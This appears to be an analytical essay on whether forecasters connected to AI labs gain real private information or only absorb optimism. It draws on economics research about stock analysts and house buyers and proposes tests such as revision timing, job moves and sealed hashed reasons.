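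The lab leaders know more than any of these people, but their forecasting records vary widely. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marked this as a failure. But according to Infobae, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026. Within Anthropic, his prediction therefore came true about a year late, at the outer limit of Todd's rule. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted AGI by the end of 2025 and, according to the scorecard, has predicted for several years running that it would arrive within a year. Musk could see xAI's unreleased models, but this evidently did not make his dates accurate.

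### Why accuracy alone does not prove private information

When progress beats expectations, everyone who leaned towards fast progress looks accurate, whether or not they had any special knowledge. Suppose a forecaster with no contacts gives a higher number than the panel on each of five tests, and has an even chance of beating the panel on each one. She would beat it on all five about 3% of the time (1/2⁵) if the tests were unrelated, but about half the time if one underlying trend drove them all.

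The real tests are much closer to the second case. Epoch AI noted that scores on the five tests in its survey were quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one general ability. If forecasters' errors on them had a correlation of 0.7, the five tests would count as about 1.3 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of sources. Todd's list covers mathematics, programming, long tasks and revenue, but better models raised all of these, so it contains far fewer independent tests than it appears to.

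Predicting faster progress has not always made forecasts more accurate, either. Open Philanthropy published an older analysis of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus. The forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Private information should help forecasters see where progress will be slow as well as where it will be fast. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 points, but they rose by 2.5. Lab staff watched that test closely, and Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model. If the forecasters were getting good information about coding from friends at the labs, it should have made this prediction more accurate. They could still have had useful information about other things, but their pattern of errors looks more like ordinary optimism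 about coding tests.

Skill is another explanation for the good records, and Lifland and Cotra might have done just as well without ties to the labs. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Cotra had worked on AI timelines for years before she came third.

Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores also don't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that Lifland's and Ege Erdil's timelines differ by decades largely because they disagree about how much the tests mean, so both could forecast the scores correctly and one would still be very wrong about the date. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did, but their median date for AGI was only three years earlier.

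Some evidence from inside the labs supports the people who discount tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If lengths double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, a 33-fold gap puts real work about 20 months behind the extrapolation. Naam also found that the gap was widening. The Redwood forecaster had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies was only two- or threefold and was not growing quickly. Part of the difference is probably because he used measured results at 50% success, while Naam used extrapolations at 80%.

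Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but objected, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that they show only that AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats top experts at everything, because that step may need data from outside the field. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained some of the speed-up. If he is right, a forecaster with excellent sources inside Anthropic could still learn little about when AI will transform the rest of the economy.

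A researcher could show that ties to labs help forecasters only by comparing connected forecasters with unconnected ones who were equally optimistic beforehand. Nobody has published such a comparison. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about AI speeding up AI research, but the groups are small and differ in much more than whom they know. FutureSearch's forecasters offer a slightly better comparison. They used the same models as *AI 2027* but expected slower progress, and a year later they found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. However, they weren't equally optimistic, and they had studied the models in a Berkeley office with Kokotajlo and Lifland, so they weren't unconnected either.

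## How economists have separated inside information from social influence

Economists have studied how personal ties affect the judgement of stock analysts and house buyers. In some of these studies the ties gave people real information, while in others they made people more optimistic than the facts justified.

A stock analyst works for a brokerage, typically follows about nine companies, and publishes forecasts of their profits along with advice to buy, hold or sell their shares. Analysts talk to the managers of those companies, sometimes know them socially, and may hope to win business or a job from them. Unlike people who forecast AI timelines, analysts soon find out whether they were right, because companies report profits every quarter and shares have a price every day.

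### Old school ties

In *Sell‐Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) collected data on where analysts and senior company managers had studied. When an analyst had an educational link to a company's managers, the analyst's recommendations on its shares earned up to 6.60% a year more than other recommendations.

That figure could mean that managers were passing information to old schoolmates, or only that analysts are better judges of people with a similar education. To find out which, the researchers used a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone.

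Before 2000, managers of American companies could give important news to favoured Wall Street analysts before the public heard it. On 10 August 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") to end the practice. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, said in the SEC's *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000) that the rule would bring all investors "into the information loop".

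The advantage from a school tie was 9.36% a year before the rule and nearly zero afterwards. It stayed large in Britain, which made no such change to its disclosure rules. The table compares these results with what different explanations would predict.

| Explanation | US before the rule | US after the rule | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers gave schoolmates private news | Advantage | Little or none | Advantage throughout |
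| A shared education made analysts better judges | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage throughout |
| Loyalty made analysts too generous | Disadvantage | Disadvantage | Disadvantage throughout |
| Stock markets changed around 2000 | Advantage | Little or none | Advantage, then little or none |
| Actual result | 9.36% a year | Nearly zero | Large throughout |

Private news is the only explanation that fits every column. The US rule changed what managers could tell analysts, but not where anyone had studied, whom they liked or how well they understood one another. It came in the same year the dot-com bubble burst, so without the British comparison, a worldwide fall in share prices could also have explained the change.

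The result after the rule is also evidence that loyalty did not distort the analysts' advice much. Analysts with school ties still had the same reasons to be kind to their schoolmates' companies, but they no longer got private news. If loyalty had been a large bias, their advice should have become worse than other analysts' advice, but it was about as good.

Economists still dispute whether the rule ended the benefits of access altogether. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) describe a survey of the research that concluded the rule had largely ended them. But they point out that many studies measure access indirectly, by factors such as shared education or distance, and so could miss subtler kinds of access. A manager who can't disclose next quarter's profits may still show by tone or emphasis which parts of the business are going well.

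### Analysts who live nearby

Being near a company also seems to help analysts forecast. In *The Geography of Equity Analysis*, Malloy (2005) found that analysts near the companies they covered made more accurate forecasts than distant ones. Share prices moved more when local analysts revised their forecasts, which suggests that investors thought local analysts knew more.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from school ties because no rule suddenly changed these analysts' distance from the companies. Better analysts might have chosen to cover companies near their homes, for instance. But the local advantage was largest for companies in small cities and remote areas, where a distant analyst probably has fewer other sources. *Do Local Analysts Know More?* found a similar pattern across 32 countries. Analysts who lived in a country forecast its companies' profits more precisely than foreign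 analysts did, especially where companies disclosed less. It is hard to see why absorbing their neighbours' enthusiasm would make local analysts more accurate, or why it would help them most where public information was poorest.

Colleagues can also pass on local information. Chen, Mayew and Yan (2022), in *Equity analyst social interactions and geographic information transmission*, studied analysts whose officemates covered other companies in the same area. Analysts with more of these officemates made more accurate forecasts, and the benefit was concentrated in certain cases, such as when they had less access to a company's managers. Talking to other forecasters can therefore add information even when none of them works for the company being forecast.

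### Banks that recommended their own clients

An underwriter is an investment bank that sells a company's shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The bank examines the company closely before the sale, so its analysts might know more about the company than anyone else. But the bank also earns large fees from the company and hopes to earn more. One bank's internal memo set out a policy against making "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

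In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) tested whether the underwriter's information or its motive mattered more. Among 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991, they found 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts made within a year of the offering. The table gives the shares' average returns relative to those of similar-sized companies.

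| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other banks' analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' recommendations did 18.4 percentage points worse over a year, when they should have done better if the underwriters' extra knowledge had been the stronger influence. They also tended to come after the shares had fallen, when the client most needed support. Prices rose less when underwriters gave the advice, so investors seem to have discounted it somewhat, but not enough. That difference in price rises could be due to chance.

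An underwriter's recommendation did not appear to add anything to one from another bank. Two years after the IPO, companies recommended only by other banks were 45.0% ahead of similar companies, and those recommended by both the underwriter and another bank were 33.6% ahead. Those recommended only by their underwriter were 18.1% behind.

To check whether the banks that did the most underwriting just had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. For 12 of 14 banks, shares did better after the bank recommended another bank's client. If the two kinds of recommendation were equally good, 12 or more of the 14 banks would show this pattern by chance less than 1% of the time.

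That still doesn't prove that the analysts were trying to please anyone, because companies choose their underwriters. Suppose five honest banks value a company's shares at $20 on average, the correct value, but their individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of $3. If the company hires the bank with the highest estimate, that bank will overvalue the shares by about $3.50 on average, and its analysts could recommend them sincerely. Comparing each bank with itself can't rule out this selection effect, because any bank will tend to be too optimistic about the companies that chose it.

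Michaely and Womack couldn't fully separate the two explanations with their data, so they asked people in the business, whose answers are informed but still only opinions. Of the 26 who replied, 23 thought conflict of interest was the better explanation, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

Malloy also found that the bias towards underwriters' clients was concentrated among analysts who were far from the company. An analyst with a business tie but little local knowledge was therefore a worse guide than one with both, which is a reason to consider business ties and local knowledge separately.

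### Careers that reward optimism

Career concerns can also give analysts a motive to please. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see salaries, so they tracked moves to and from the ten most prestigious firms.

The most accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious firm, and the least accurate were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up each year, so a 90% increase raises the chance to roughly 5%. When analysts covered their own firm's underwriting clients, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered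 more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

These results show what brokerages rewarded, but not that anyone changed a forecast to get the reward. If sincere optimists get promoted and sincere pessimists don't, the leading firms will fill up with optimists anyway.

Conformity can influence forecasts, as optimism can. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts therefore had good reason to keep unusual opinions to themselves, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

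*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* comes closer to showing that forecasts themselves change. Analysts who cover banks could later work for some of the companies they assess. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for these possible employers, but their last was relatively pessimistic, and a low final forecast is easier for the bank to beat when it reports its profits. The same analysts showed no such pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them, so general optimism can't explain it. Those with the most biased forecasts of possible employers were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Of these studies, this one most resembles the case of an AI forecaster who might later work for a lab.

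Bias and information can come from the same relationship. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who began with optimistic forecasts and ended with pessimistic ones were more accurate in the end and less likely to be fired. This pattern was strongest where profits were hard to predict and company insiders were selling a lot of shares. Ke and Yu suggest that the analysts were pleasing managers to get better access to private information. If so, a researcher who checked only the final forecasts would conclude that the analysts were well informed, but miss that their earlier forecasts had misled people.

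### House buyers and their distant friends

The studies of analysts can show that someone had useful information or a motive to mislead. Showing that friends change one another's beliefs without passing on useful information is harder. Shalizi and Thomas proved that friends may agree because they share a hidden trait. Bailey, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *The Economic Effects of Social Networks*, avoided this problem by studying friends who lived far apart.

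The study combined anonymised Facebook friendships with property records for 1.4 million people in Los Angeles County and 525,000 house sales. Everyone in the study faced the same local housing market, but their friends were spread across different ones. For most people, average house prices where their friends lived fell by between 5.2% and 10.1% from 2008 to 2010.

To exclude what people had seen in their own neighbourhoods, the researchers used only the price changes that distant friends had experienced. A rise of five percentage points in friends' house prices, about the width of that range, had these effects:

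- The chance that a renter in 2010 would own a home by 2012 rose by three percentage points, from a base of 18%.
- People who bought a house chose one that was 1.6% larger.
- Buyers paid 2.3% more for a given house, or about $11,500 on a $500,000 home.

People with friends in Boston may well differ from people with friends in Miami in ways that could affect how they buy houses. But those differences stay roughly the same from year to year, while prices in Boston and Miami rise and fall at different times. If people with friends in Boston become keener to buy after Boston prices rise, and less keen after they fall, a fixed difference between the groups can't be the reason. Some people in the data bought more than one house, and the same person paid more after a year in which house prices rose where their friends lived.

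A trait can still bias the results if its effect varies from year to year. A technology boom, for example, might raise both a programmer's income in Los Angeles and house prices near her friends in Silicon Valley. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only retirees and people in jobs that aren't concentrated in particular places, such as teachers, and the results held.

A survey of 1,242 Facebook users in Los Angeles helped explain why. People whose friends had seen stronger house price growth were more likely to call property in their area a good investment, and the link was stronger among those who regularly discussed property investment with friends. Bailey and colleagues tested other explanations, such as an expected inheritance or a wish to keep up with friends, and found no evidence for them.

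The most important result for separating information from contagion is that people responded no more strongly to the friends' house prices that better predicted future prices in Los Angeles. People who were learning sensibly should have given those prices more weight. They may instead have been influenced by their friends' mood or put too much trust in weak evidence, and either would count as contagion.

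*Social Networks and Housing Markets* (Bailey, Cao and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, found that these individual responses added up to changes in house prices and sales across whole counties, so the market didn't simply cancel out the mistakes. When many people's friends have the same experience, their shared optimism can raise the price that everyone else uses as a guide.

### What a good test needs

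The studies that best separate the possible causes have a dated outcome, a comparison group, and a change in access unrelated to what people already believed.

| Study | Dated outcome | Comparison group | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Share returns after each recommendation | Analysts without school ties, and analysts in Britain | A rule against private disclosure |
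| Michaely and Womack | Share returns over the following year | Other banks, and the same bank's advice on other companies | None |
| Bailey and colleagues | House purchases and prices paid | People in the same city with friends elsewhere | House prices in distant cities |

Researchers need a dated outcome to tell whether people with ties were better informed or just more confident. They also need a comparison group to separate the effect of a tie from a boom or crash that affects everyone. The unrelated change deals with selection, and Michaely and Womack had to rely on a survey because they lacked one. For house buyers, what friends had to talk about changed while the friendships stayed the same, but this served the same purpose.

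Such a change can also come from outside financial regulation. Liu, Yang and Ward used the Covid lockdowns of 2020 to study analysts who lived near the companies they covered. A lockdown made it hard to visit a company across town, regardless of what the analyst thought of its prospects. Lockdowns also affected the companies' profits, so the useful comparison is between local and distant analysts.

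AI timelines are harder to study, partly because there are so few forecasters. Well-known independent ones number in the dozens at most, and many of them talk to one another. Michaely and Womack's gap of 18.4 points, based on 214 recommendations, had a standard error of about eight points. With only 20 recommendations, split the same way and equally variable, the standard error would have been about 26 points, too large to distinguish even that gap from chance.

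The outcomes of AI timeline forecasts also take too long to arrive. An analyst who follows nine companies can learn from about 36 quarterly profit reports a year. Someone who forecasts when AI will automate AI research may wait years for a single result, and their job, friends and forecasts may change several times before then.

Economists can use share prices to score stock recommendations regularly. Share prices also roughly reflect what investors already know, so a recommendation that beats the market probably contains new information. AI timelines have no market price, and the share prices of AI companies are a poor substitute because they also depend on competition, costs and interest rates. When a connected forecaster names an earlier date than everyone else, researchers therefore can't use a price to judge how much of her reasoning was already public.

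## Tests that could be run on AI forecasters

Without a market price, researchers would have to compare forecasters with one another. They could look at who revises first, who is more accurate, and what happens when someone's ties or a lab's secrecy changes. Eight tests of this kind could help separate private information from contagion and selection. For each explanation, the table lists the results to expect if it accounts for most of the agreement between connected forecasters and the labs.

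| Test | Private information | Contagion | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | Connected forecasters revise before public releases, and others follow | They revise when the talk around labs changes, and often reverse later | No consistent lead |
| 2. Short-dated questions | They predict both fast and slow results better | They lean the way their friends lean, with no gain in accuracy | They do no better than equally optimistic outsiders |
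| 3. Direction | Nobody can predict their next revision | Their dates drift towards their friends' dates | Their revisions look like anyone else's |
| 4. Moves | Dates change soon after someone joins a lab, and the advantage fades within months of leaving | Dates change gradually and stay changed after the person leaves | Dates were already early before the move |
| 5. Different labs | Friends of different labs disagree until the labs publish | They go on disagreeing afterwards | They disagreed before they made those friends |
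| 6. Secrecy | Their advantage grows when labs share less with the public, and shrinks when friends stop talking | Little change, because moods need no secrets | No change |
| 7. Sealed reasons | Specific facts that later prove true | Other people's opinions and confidence | Arguments the forecaster already held |
| 8. Separate teams | Teams without ties are less accurate | Teams without ties give different dates and are at least as accurate | Teams with similar starting views give the same dates |

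Several explanations may be true at once, so real results would probably fall somewhere between the columns.

### Who revises first

Opinion about timelines has moved in waves, as it would if forecasters were picking up views from one another. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, after o1 and o3, and then gave way to scepticism. In early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon be rapidly improving itself, although according to 80,000 Hours, AI had just become a bit more useful every month. But published test results also disappointed people in 2025 and impressed them in 2026, so forecasters could have changed their minds each time without talking to anyone.

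Public news is the main confounder for this test. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the Associated Press story the same day. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had "updated many towards shorter timelines". When forecasters all change their forecasts in the same week like this, the shift is mostly evidence that they read the same report.

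The weeks before such a report are more informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR's team spent 11 weeks between August and October on the work and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. During that time, several people in the same circles as the AI Futures Project had information the project would have badly wanted. Yet the project published its revision five days after the report, and Lifland and colleagues called the report their biggest single source. METR seems to have kept the information secret, although forecasters who publish once a quarter could have changed their minds earlier and waited to publish.

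Nobody has published a full comparison of which forecasters revise first. Some of the data exist, because forecasters date their posts, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tracked changes in their own medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. But people often publish a belief long after forming it. On 6 April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, announced that he had almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He wrote in his post for Redwood Research that he had mostly changed his mind in February, although the timing of the announcement looks like inside knowledge because Anthropic announced its Mythos model the next day.

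### The timing test on Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026

Kokotajlo revised his forecast on 2 April 2026, five days before the same announcement. He moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Most of the reasons Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave were public that day. METR had released an improved version of its time-horizon measurements, and there were results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's coding agent had reached yearly revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo concluded from the measurements that time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously assumed. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

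The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to lab researchers' opinions. Mythos was not yet public, but Anthropic's staff had been using it for several weeks, so the researchers who were repeating their early dates to Kokotajlo's group in private may have had it in mind. A rough calculation can show whether his revision needed any such help. Suppose that the best public model had an 80% time horizon of one hour, that a year of work is 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant:

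months to go = doubling time × log₂(hours needed / hours today)

| Doubling time | Time horizon needed | Months to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years (6,000 hours) | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years (6,000 hours) | 50 |
| 4 months | 1 year (2,000 hours) | 44 |

The new doubling time alone brings the milestone forward by about 19 months, which is roughly the whole of Kokotajlo's revision. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward another six months. His group's full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it assumes that AI speeds up its own development, and each change would shift those dates somewhat less. Even so, someone with no friends at Anthropic could have made a revision of about this size from the published numbers. Lowering the requirement was a personal judgement, and if lab researchers' confidence influenced any part of the revision, it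 was probably that part.

Over the next six months, events supported the revision:

- On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos. An early analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, estimated from its test scores that the 50% time horizon had gone from about 12 hours to 87 since Opus 4.6, or nearly three doublings in two months.
- On 8 May METR published its own figure of 3.1 hours at 80% success.
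- In June Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code.
- In August Kokotajlo moved his median again, to November 2027, though *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group's timelines as not much changed.

He had not reversed the April revision by 2 October, as he might have if he had made it in a passing mood. But the size of the jump suggests that he didn't know much about Mythos. With a four-month doubling time, two months would produce half a doubling, whereas METR's figure implies about one and a half doublings since Opus 4.6. A forecaster who knew that in advance would have had good reason to choose a doubling time shorter than four months.

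Greenblatt's guesses from the same week support the same conclusion. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published before the Mythos announcement, he tried to describe what was then true inside the labs. He mentioned Mythos by name, so he knew it existed, but he underestimated how good it was. He expected the best internal models to have an 80% time horizon of a bit less than two hours, well below the 3.1 hours that METR soon measured.

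The April revision therefore looks mostly like a response to public evidence. That doesn't rule out selection, since Kokotajlo may lean towards extrapolating trends. The timing test would be stronger if a researcher repeated it on several dozen revisions, including some by people with no lab ties.

### Short questions, and bets by lab staff

Questions about AI models' test scores or release dates next quarter could show fairly quickly whether having friends at a lab makes forecasters more accurate. Forecasting panels already ask such questions, and Todd has scored groups of forecasters on recent ones, but the published results don't show which forecasters know people at labs. A panel could fix this by asking its members each month whether they had talked about AI progress with anyone at a lab.

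Comparing the accuracy of connected forecasters with that of equally optimistic outsiders would require many questions. If the connected forecasters were right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the outsiders on 60%, each group would have to answer about 180 unrelated questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI progress tend to be closely related, so the test would need even more.

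Lab employees clearly know things that help with some of these questions. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

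There may have been other cases. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet a total of $309,486. This pattern is suspicious, but nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI staff owned the accounts.

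In a larger case that has less to do with AI, US authorities charged a Google security engineer with fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The engineer allegedly bet on what people were searching for on Google. In September, the engineer's lawyers asked a court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

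The OpenAI cases are good evidence that private information has value over days or weeks. They provide little evidence about longer forecasts, because knowing that a browser will launch on Tuesday does not help predict when AI will automate research. They also complicate the test, because if insiders bet, the market price moves before the announcement, and a stranger who watches the price learns what a lab employee's friends know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reported that the markets had courted insiders because their bets were a useful "signal". The markets have since begun trying to stop insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), so prices may carry less of this information in future.

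Differences in optimism are the main confounder, since anyone who tends to expect fast progress looks well informed in a year of fast progress. Vague questions also make forecasts hard to score. Cotra predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. After AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong. But when she scored her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result "a bit more ambiguous" than she had assumed.

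### Revisions that all go one way

A well-informed forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because she should already have made any change she could foresee.

If a forecaster said 2040, her friends said 2030, and she closed a fifth of the remaining gap every quarter, her next four dates would be 2038, early 2036, 2035 and 2034. After the first two, anyone could predict the third. She should have moved as soon as she heard her friends' views if they were good evidence, and otherwise stayed at 2040.

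A well-calibrated forecaster can still make a large change in one direction. Suppose she starts at 15% and has a chance x of reaching 30% at some point. Her average future probability is then at least x × 30%. This average has to equal the 15% she started with, so x can be at most one half. She could therefore double her probability up to half the time, and Greenblatt's change was slightly less than a doubling. The same reasoning gives at most a one-in-four chance of going from 15% to 60%.

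A run of revisions in the same direction is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April, August and November 2026. If each revision were a coin toss, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had lengthened their timelines the year before. The revisions also aren't independent. If AI progresses much faster than almost anyone expected, people will learn this gradually and keep revising in the same direction, even though none of them could have known the direction beforehand. We can observe only one history of AI, so a long run might come from biased forecasters or from one big surprise.

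In a year without news, forecast dates should get slightly later. If a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, the median is ten years away. If a year passes without it, 19 years remain and the median is nine and a half years away, so the median date is half a year later than before. Dates that kept getting earlier through quiet periods would therefore be more suspicious than dates that got earlier after strong results.

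Researchers could also check whether forecasters become surer as they revise. On average, the square of a forecaster's revision should equal the fall in her variance. Suppose her uncertainty has a standard deviation of five years, or a variance of 25. If her average date moves three years earlier after a wave of excitement and three years later when it passes, her variance should have fallen by 9 + 9 = 18, to 7, which is a standard deviation of about 2.6 years. If she is still as unsure as at the start, she was probably reacting to noise, though one such case proves little because the rule holds only on average. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project about this, it replied that uncertainty should normally shrink but could grow if timelines got longer.

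The main confounder is that people are often slow to absorb good evidence, which produces the same drift as contagion. Comparing connected forecasters with others would help, since both may be slow but only the connected ones should drift towards a lab's dates. Nobody seems to have done this for AI timelines. Few people have published enough revisions, and it is hard to conclude much from only a few. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, for example, Greenblatt thought that full automation of AI research within three years had become roughly half as likely, but by the following April he had almost doubled his probability of a similar outcome.

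### People who change jobs or cities

A researcher could collect forecasts from people before and after they join or leave a lab, or move to or from the Bay Area, and compare them with forecasts from similar people who stayed where they were. If people who moved shortened their median timelines by four years over the following year, and the others shortened theirs by two, the move would account for about two years of the change.

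Tracking people's forecasts after they leave a lab could help distinguish inside information from beliefs absorbed there. If a former employee's forecasts are unusually accurate at first but no better than other people's within about six months, the advantage probably came from knowledge of unreleased work. If the person still forecasts early dates long after that knowledge is stale, they may have absorbed a belief, although lasting skills learned at the lab could also explain the forecasts.

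The main confounder is that people tend to move to the Bay Area when their views are already changing. Someone who has just become convinced that AI is close may apply to a lab that month, and her median forecast would probably have kept getting earlier wherever she lived. A Bay Area fellowship with more good applicants than places could solve this by choosing randomly among the borderline ones and asking everyone for a forecast beforehand, then again after six months and two years.

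No published study has followed people this way. Existing records are poor because many people stop publishing forecasts when they join a lab. Starting a study now would be cheap, but recording enough job moves could take several years.

### Friends at different labs

The labs' published accounts of how much AI speeds up their research differ so much that forecasters with friends at different labs should hear different things. The most useful question to ask these forecasters would be when the first company will automate AI research. That question has a single right answer, so a forecaster's date shouldn't depend on where her friends work, except while those friends know something others don't. If forecasters with friends at Anthropic still gave earlier dates than those with friends at Google DeepMind a year after both companies had published their results, the Anthropic group would be giving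 too much weight to what their friends tell them.

Greenblatt's post on the present state of AI shows that a forecaster with ties to labs can compare them in a way others can check. He guessed in April that AI was speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much more at both than at Google DeepMind. His guess fits the labs' later reports. A reader asked why he ranked Anthropic first when OpenAI's public models seemed better at difficult programming. Questions like this could reveal whether a guess rests on private information.

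The main confounder is that the labs may be progressing at different rates. According to Lorica, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. If the labs do differ, forecasters with friends at Anthropic would be right to describe faster progress there, and wrong only if they assumed the whole industry had sped up as much. Many forecasters also have friends at several labs. No one has collected data on which forecasters know people at which labs, and some forecasters would reasonably refuse to say.

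### Changes in secrecy

Regulation FD gave economists a date on which private conversations became less useful. AI has no equivalent rule, but labs change what they reveal. In October and November 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over confidential information, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access.

The dismissals could be a useful natural experiment because they happened at one lab. If OpenAI's employees have since become more guarded, forecasters who relied on friends there should lose some of their advantage on short-dated questions about OpenAI, while forecasters with friends at Anthropic keep theirs. If the first group's AI timelines stay just as short without those conversations, private information probably wasn't keeping them short.

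The main confounder is that a lab may become more secretive because it has found something important. Forecasts by people with ties to the lab would then get worse partly because its progress had become harder to predict. A dismissal or a new law makes a better test than a lab's decision to hold back a model, because it is less likely to coincide with a breakthrough. Nobody has run this test either. The dates of the changes are public and enough forecasts may exist from before October, but researchers would still have to learn who relied on whom for information.

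### Sealed reasons

A forecaster who revises her forecast because of confidential information can't explain the change in public. But she could write down her reason now and publish a cryptographic hash of it, which would let her prove later that she hadn't changed what she wrote.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the text from its code, or to find a second text with the same code. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whether the text is a sentence or a book.

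Suppose the forecaster writes that a friend at a lab told her in May about a model that could run experiments unaided for a week. She adds a line of random characters and publishes the hash of the whole text with her new median. Without the random line, someone could work out what she wrote by hashing likely sentences until one matched. A year later, when the model is public, she publishes the full text. Anyone can then calculate its hash to confirm that she wrote it before the release, and judge whether the fact was true and justified the size of her revision.

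The main confounder is that a forecaster could seal ten different reasons and open only the one that came true. Someone else should therefore record every hash when she publishes it and set the opening date then. She may also be mistaken about her own reasons, and cite a fact from a friend when the friend's excitement moved her. Opening the text could expose the friend, and METR's staff could not take part without breaking their confidentiality rules. No AI forecaster seems to have tried this systematically, so the data would have to come from new forecasts.

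Something similar happened by accident with Anthropic's August risk report, which had a public and a private version. METR read both and published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

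In August, a friend who had seen the private version could truthfully have said that the speed-up might already have reached a factor of two. The public learned this about three months later. Much of the evidence behind METR's main assessment is still confidential, though METR listed which important kinds it could and couldn't discuss. If Anthropic releases the confidential evidence once it is out of date, readers will be able to check how well METR's conclusions followed from it.

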